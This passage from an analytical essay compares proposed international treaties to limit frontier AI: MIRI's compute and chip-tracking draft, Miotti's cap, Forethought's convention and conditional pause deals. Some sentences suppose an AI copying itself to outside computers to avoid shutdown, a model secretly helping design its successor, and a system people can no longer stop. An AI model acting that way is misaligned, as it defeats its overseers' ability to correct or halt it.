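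To enforce the limit, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a smaller hidden cluster would be of little use for illegal training. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds a machine the process requires.

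A fixed limit would not work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and nobody would have to report it. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, or make chips harder to monitor. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

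Countries that stayed out would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country appeared to be building a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or destroy its larger chip clusters, and others could still attack it if it started building a superintelligence.

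### Where the draft relies on shared belief

Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join "once they understand AI risks better". They ask governments to accept a weaker claim about the risk than MIRI's book does, writing that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. But at 10%, a government's decision depends much more on how it weighs disaster against success than it would if extinction were nearly certain. Their draft therefore needs less agreement on facts than the book's argument, but more on values.

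Once the two main powers have signed, many of the rules could work regardless of what members believe. For example, the draft treats any training that breaks its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible could still obey a rule about chips and operations.

| Provision | Who must believe in the danger | What else could support it |
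|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | The United States and China, when they sign | Compensation beforehand; chip monitoring afterwards |
| Chip tracking | Nobody, once governments have accepted it | Inspections, sales records, satellite images |
| Research limits | Governments that must police their own scientists | Penalties and whistleblowers |
| No chips for outsiders | The few countries that control the supply | Export controls |
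| Force against violators | The attackers, and members who promise not to retaliate | Military strength |
| Tighter limits later | Both the United States and China | Nothing in the draft |
| Giving up chips on leaving | Nobody; a country that leaves may have stopped believing | Sanctions or the threat of force |

The research limits probably depend more than the rest of the treaty on governments believing they are needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach to AI. Foreign inspectors would struggle to find such a project, so enforcement would depend heavily on how hard each government looked for it at home.

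Another difficulty is that the council's voting rules would probably keep the initial limits in place. The United States and China would each have a veto, so whichever was less worried could block any lasting tightening, and the other could block any loosening. The head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

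Short-notice inspections of suspected sites would also need the council's consensus, so China could veto an inspection in China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the book's website, let a majority of a 15-member council order one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. A veto makes the agreement easier for a great power to sign, but it leaves each side relying on its own spies when it most wants to inspect the other's sites.

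### A simpler cap and a planned convention

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), requires less. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹. Countries would report where their large concentrations of chips are and meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. They would negotiate later over an agency to verify compliance, and would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

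This version is easier to sign but much harder to enforce. Its preamble also has governments affirm that AI poses risks "at least as severe as those from nuclear war", though the treaty may work without that shared belief. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1% might accept the cap but refuse to sign that sentence. Negotiators could delete it without changing any of the rules.

In a note, the research organisation Forethought suggests that governments postpone most of the argument. They would define in advance a point at which AI begins to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts, guided by benchmarks and economic data, would decide when that point had come. The United States would commit now to pausing frontier AI development for a month at that point and holding a convention. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates, who would draft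 treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and other matters.

Governments could accept this plan without agreeing today on how dangerous AI is or what the rules should be. A leading country that was more than a month ahead would also keep its lead. But a month is very little time for such talks, judging by the pandemic negotiations. Forethought answers that governments could do much of the drafting beforehand and AI could help with the rest. It concedes that the plan might fail if the leader were only a few months ahead.

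One objection is that leaders who don't see the danger coming won't want to pause when the time comes. Forethought replies that advocates can make them more likely to see it, but this again relies on persuasion. A commenter noted that the same scepticism could help, because some countries might promise larger concessions if they expected never to have to make them.

### A deal that uses the disagreement

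A contingent clause is a treaty duty that takes effect only if a stated event is observed. Existential Risk Observatory proposed its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME, building on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, specify that national safety institutes would test models above a computation threshold during development, and that a finding of unacceptable risk would trigger a pause.

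An example with invented numbers shows why a sceptical government might sign. Suppose the trigger is a finding that an AI can copy itself to outside computers and avoid being shut down, much like the best crux in the 2023 debate. State A puts the chance of the trigger being met within five years at 60%, and state B puts it at 5%. B would lose 100 by pausing. A values B's pause at 100 if the trigger is met and at nothing otherwise.

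| Proposal | Expected value to A | Expected cost to B | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B pauses whatever happens | 0.60 × 100 = 60 | 100 | No; B needs at least 100 and A will pay at most 60 |
| B pauses only if the trigger is met | 0.60 × 100 = 60 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | Yes, for a concession worth between 5 and 60 |

Suppose A offers a trade concession that lowers A's payoff by 8 and raises B's by 8. B then expects to gain 3 (8 − 5) and A expects to gain 52 (60 − 8), although neither has changed its mind.

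The gain comes entirely from the disagreement. If both states put the chance at 60%, B would expect to lose 60 from the promise and A would expect to gain 60, leaving nothing to share. The same holds if both put it at 5%, with an expected loss and gain of 5. A briefing that convinced B of A's estimate would therefore make this deal impossible, though B might then want to pause in its own interest.

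The agreement is a bet. A gets the better deal if the true chance of the trigger is above 8%, and B does if it is below 8%. Both expect to win, which should make them a little suspicious. Like the players in Fey and Ramsay's dice game, B should ask why A is so willing to take part. If A has secret test results, its eagerness is evidence that the trigger is likely. Once B's estimate passes 8%, a concession of 8 is no longer enough. The bet works best when the two states have the same information but interpret it differently, like the two groups in the 2023 debate.

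### How the conditional pause could fail

Once the trigger is met, B has an incentive to break its promise. It has already received 8 and would lose 100 by keeping the promise, which would leave it 92 worse off than if it had never signed. If it refuses, it keeps the 8. To solve this commitment problem, A would need to threaten a penalty above 100, or above 200 if B thought A was only 50% likely to carry out the threat.

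A also can't easily distinguish an honest sceptic from a government that never intends to pause, because both will sign for a small payment. The promise may still be worth buying. If A thinks there is a one in four chance that B will keep its word, the promise is worth 15 to A, almost twice what it pays. But A might rely on the promise and neglect its other precautions.

B might instead hide the trigger. Its companies would see the dangerous ability first, and its national institute might be the only one allowed to test for it. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument that national institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own countries, and so would have to recognise each other's results. B's own officials could then decide whether B had to pause.

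Even if everyone saw the result, B could dispute what it meant. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who says a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that answers questions about biology might not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti recommends deciding what result would convince policymakers, then designing a test around it. This could be a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI's help. Governments could agree on the test and the pass mark before anyone knew the result, as the opponents in the study of political rigidity did. They would still need to check how each institute applied them, since many of the economists in the DACA study did not follow the definition they were given.

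The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set a default outcome for disputes. If a participant reported serious Iranian violations to the UN Security Council, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, so Iran's friends could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned in law. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, and compliance has been incomplete.

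An AI treaty could similarly require a pause as soon as one side reported the trigger, and let development resume only when a joint panel cleared it. That would stop B from delaying, but B would worry about false alarms. If B saw a 20% chance of A forcing a pause when the trigger had not been met, its estimated chance of having to pause would rise from 5% to 24% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20). It would then want a concession of at least 24. A would still expect to gain, but it would have to concede several times as much as it would without this protection.

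### Framework treaties and the question of when to stop

Governments can also sign a general treaty and add the details later. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, they promised to study and protect the ozone layer without accepting specific cuts, which the Montreal Protocol added two years later. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI by José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas. Countries would accept precise duties where they were confident and looser ones elsewhere. To keep the treaty from remaining vague, they would list the later agreements at the start and set timetables for negotiating them.

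The obvious weakness is that the second stage may never produce much. The climate convention of 1992 led to the weak Kyoto Protocol, and the pandemic agreement still lacks its annex. AI could also advance a long way during the negotiations.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes reversing the order of the ozone agreements. The limits would begin at once, and governments would decide later when to relax them. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions for doing so, and member countries would have to approve them. Finke gives governments the final decision because they might disagree with a council of experts. Governments might worry about different harms, such as unemployment instead of extinction, or be more or less cautious than the experts. A government that expected to be overruled might refuse to join.

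Choosing the conditions is difficult. "Experts agree that it is safe to continue" is close to what the parties want to know, but they could argue indefinitely about whether that condition had been met. They could easily check whether a fixed date had passed, but they would learn nothing about the danger from it. Finke expects beliefs about AI risk to converge as the risks become more apparent. That is possible, but it has not happened for the parties in this example.

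If the parties still disagreed after five years, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. This favours the less worried countries, which can get their way by refusing to agree. MIRI's draft has no end date and requires consensus to loosen the limits, so deadlock favours the more worried countries. No rule for deadlock is neutral, and parties who expect to go on disagreeing should probably bargain hardest over which one to adopt.

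The right to leave raises the same issue. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice and the surrender of the chips. A sceptical government would find Finke's terms easier to accept, but its rivals would have less time to react if it left.

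### Small groups and payments

A treaty among a few countries needs fewer governments to agree. In 1922 five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of their warships and required them to scrap dozens of large ones. An AI treaty could start with only two members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

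Those two years would give the founders time to recruit other countries. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others under which an international body would certify countries that enforced safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country outside the treaty would then have a commercial reason to join, whatever it thought about the risk of extinction.

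Such pressure works badly on a country that can manage without the founders' markets and chips. China has its own emerging chip industry, so a group that excluded it would have much less influence. Members can also change their minds, as Japan did in 1934 when it gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty. A new arms race followed.

Incentives can bring in countries or people who gain too little from the treaty itself. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to sell their knowledge. It did not have to change their opinions about nuclear proliferation. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who would lose their jobs under the ban. Countries that agreed to inspections could get access to AI chips and services, much as members of the Non-Proliferation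 Treaty received civilian nuclear technology.

Apart from the risk of extortion, the difficulty is the size of the payment. The United States and China would give up the most, and it is hard to see who could afford to compensate both. In the example, A would pay at most 60 for a certain pause, and B would accept no less than 100. Payments are therefore better suited to bringing in later members than to persuading the two leaders.

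### Verification that needs no trust

Even governments that feared superintelligence equally would hesitate to stop if they couldn't tell whether their rivals had stopped too, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines ways to check compliance "rather than relying on goodwill", such as locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that the results of a safety test are authentic. Confirming test results would make it harder for B to hide the trigger.

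The largest data centres are fairly easy to find because they need as much power as a small city. One H100 chip alone uses about 700 watts, similar to an average American home. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 of these chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Inspectors could also limit how chips are connected, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they allowed only slow cables, a company could keep serving its customers but could not easily train a new system.

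The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, which give countries evidence they can believe without having to trust each other.

AI inspectors would have a harder job in some respects. They might learn military or commercial secrets while examining a data centre. Secure monitoring devices built into the chips could reduce that problem, but Scher and colleagues expect the devices to take two to five years to develop. Checking what people are doing with a finished model is also harder than checking whether they are training a new one. A capable model could help design its successor while appearing to do ordinary work.

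Verification also can't give a government a reason to comply. At the lower risk levels in the earlier race example, inspectors would only reveal violations, so the treaty would also need penalties.

### Agreement on rules without agreement on reasons

Negotiators may be able to agree on a rule without agreeing on why they want it. In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, people can pass a law protecting endangered species even if some think humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others think an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

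The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example of agreement without shared reasons. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in discussions about its foundations, reported that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

An AI treaty could attract a similar mixture of supporters. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that AI will take control, but they note that a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, criminal misuse and conflict between great powers. To keep the support of people with these different concerns, the treaty should probably say little about its reasons, unlike the preamble to Miotti's draft.

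Leaving the reasons out of a treaty makes it easier to sign but harder to apply, because the parties would need those reasons to interpret the rules. Suppose a company asked for permission to train a medical system with 10²⁵ operations. A government worried about extinction would ask whether the system had general abilities, and one worried about unemployment would ask how many doctors it would replace. A government worried only about its rival's army might approve it immediately. Finke argues that the parties would also have to agree on which danger they were trying to avoid before they could accurately decide whether AI had become safe enough to end the limits.

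### If the trigger comes too late

People who want persuasion first have a serious objection to conditional treaties, which assume that governments will see the danger while they can still act on it. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so governments have to stop before anyone trains such a system. Once it exists, they say, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train. They add that during the wait more chips would spread around the world and governments might build secret data centres. The treaty draft on the book's website advises against smaller first steps because MIRI isn't confident that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late.

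In the example, A valued a pause after the trigger at 100 because it assumed the pause would still work. If there were only a one in ten chance of stopping in time, B's promise would be worth 6 to A, so A would not give up 8 for it.

Moving the trigger earlier helps only up to a point. If the parties chose an early warning sign that B thought had a 70% chance of appearing, B's expected cost would rise from 5 to 70, and A would have to pay at least that much for something close to a certain pause. The original deal was cheap because B considered the trigger unlikely, and B will probably not think that about a sign that appears early enough to be safe. If the danger could arrive with little warning, governments would have to act on a belief they already held to halt in time.

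That is a good argument for persuasion, but it does not make persuasion more likely to succeed. Advocates would also have to convince governments in time, and eight weeks of discussion hardly moved the sceptics in the 2023 debate. Governments that remain unconvinced could still prepare for a pause. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes a gradual path to the full agreement, beginning with tracking chips domestically and sharing limited information. Later, the United States and China would warn each other of large training runs and test inspection methods together.

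These preparations would burden B much less than a pause, and they could shorten the delay once a trigger was met. If they raised the chance of stopping in time from one in ten to one in two, B's promise would be worth 30 to A instead of 6, and A could again justify the concession. The preparations would not help if the first clear sign of danger came from a system that people could no longer stop.
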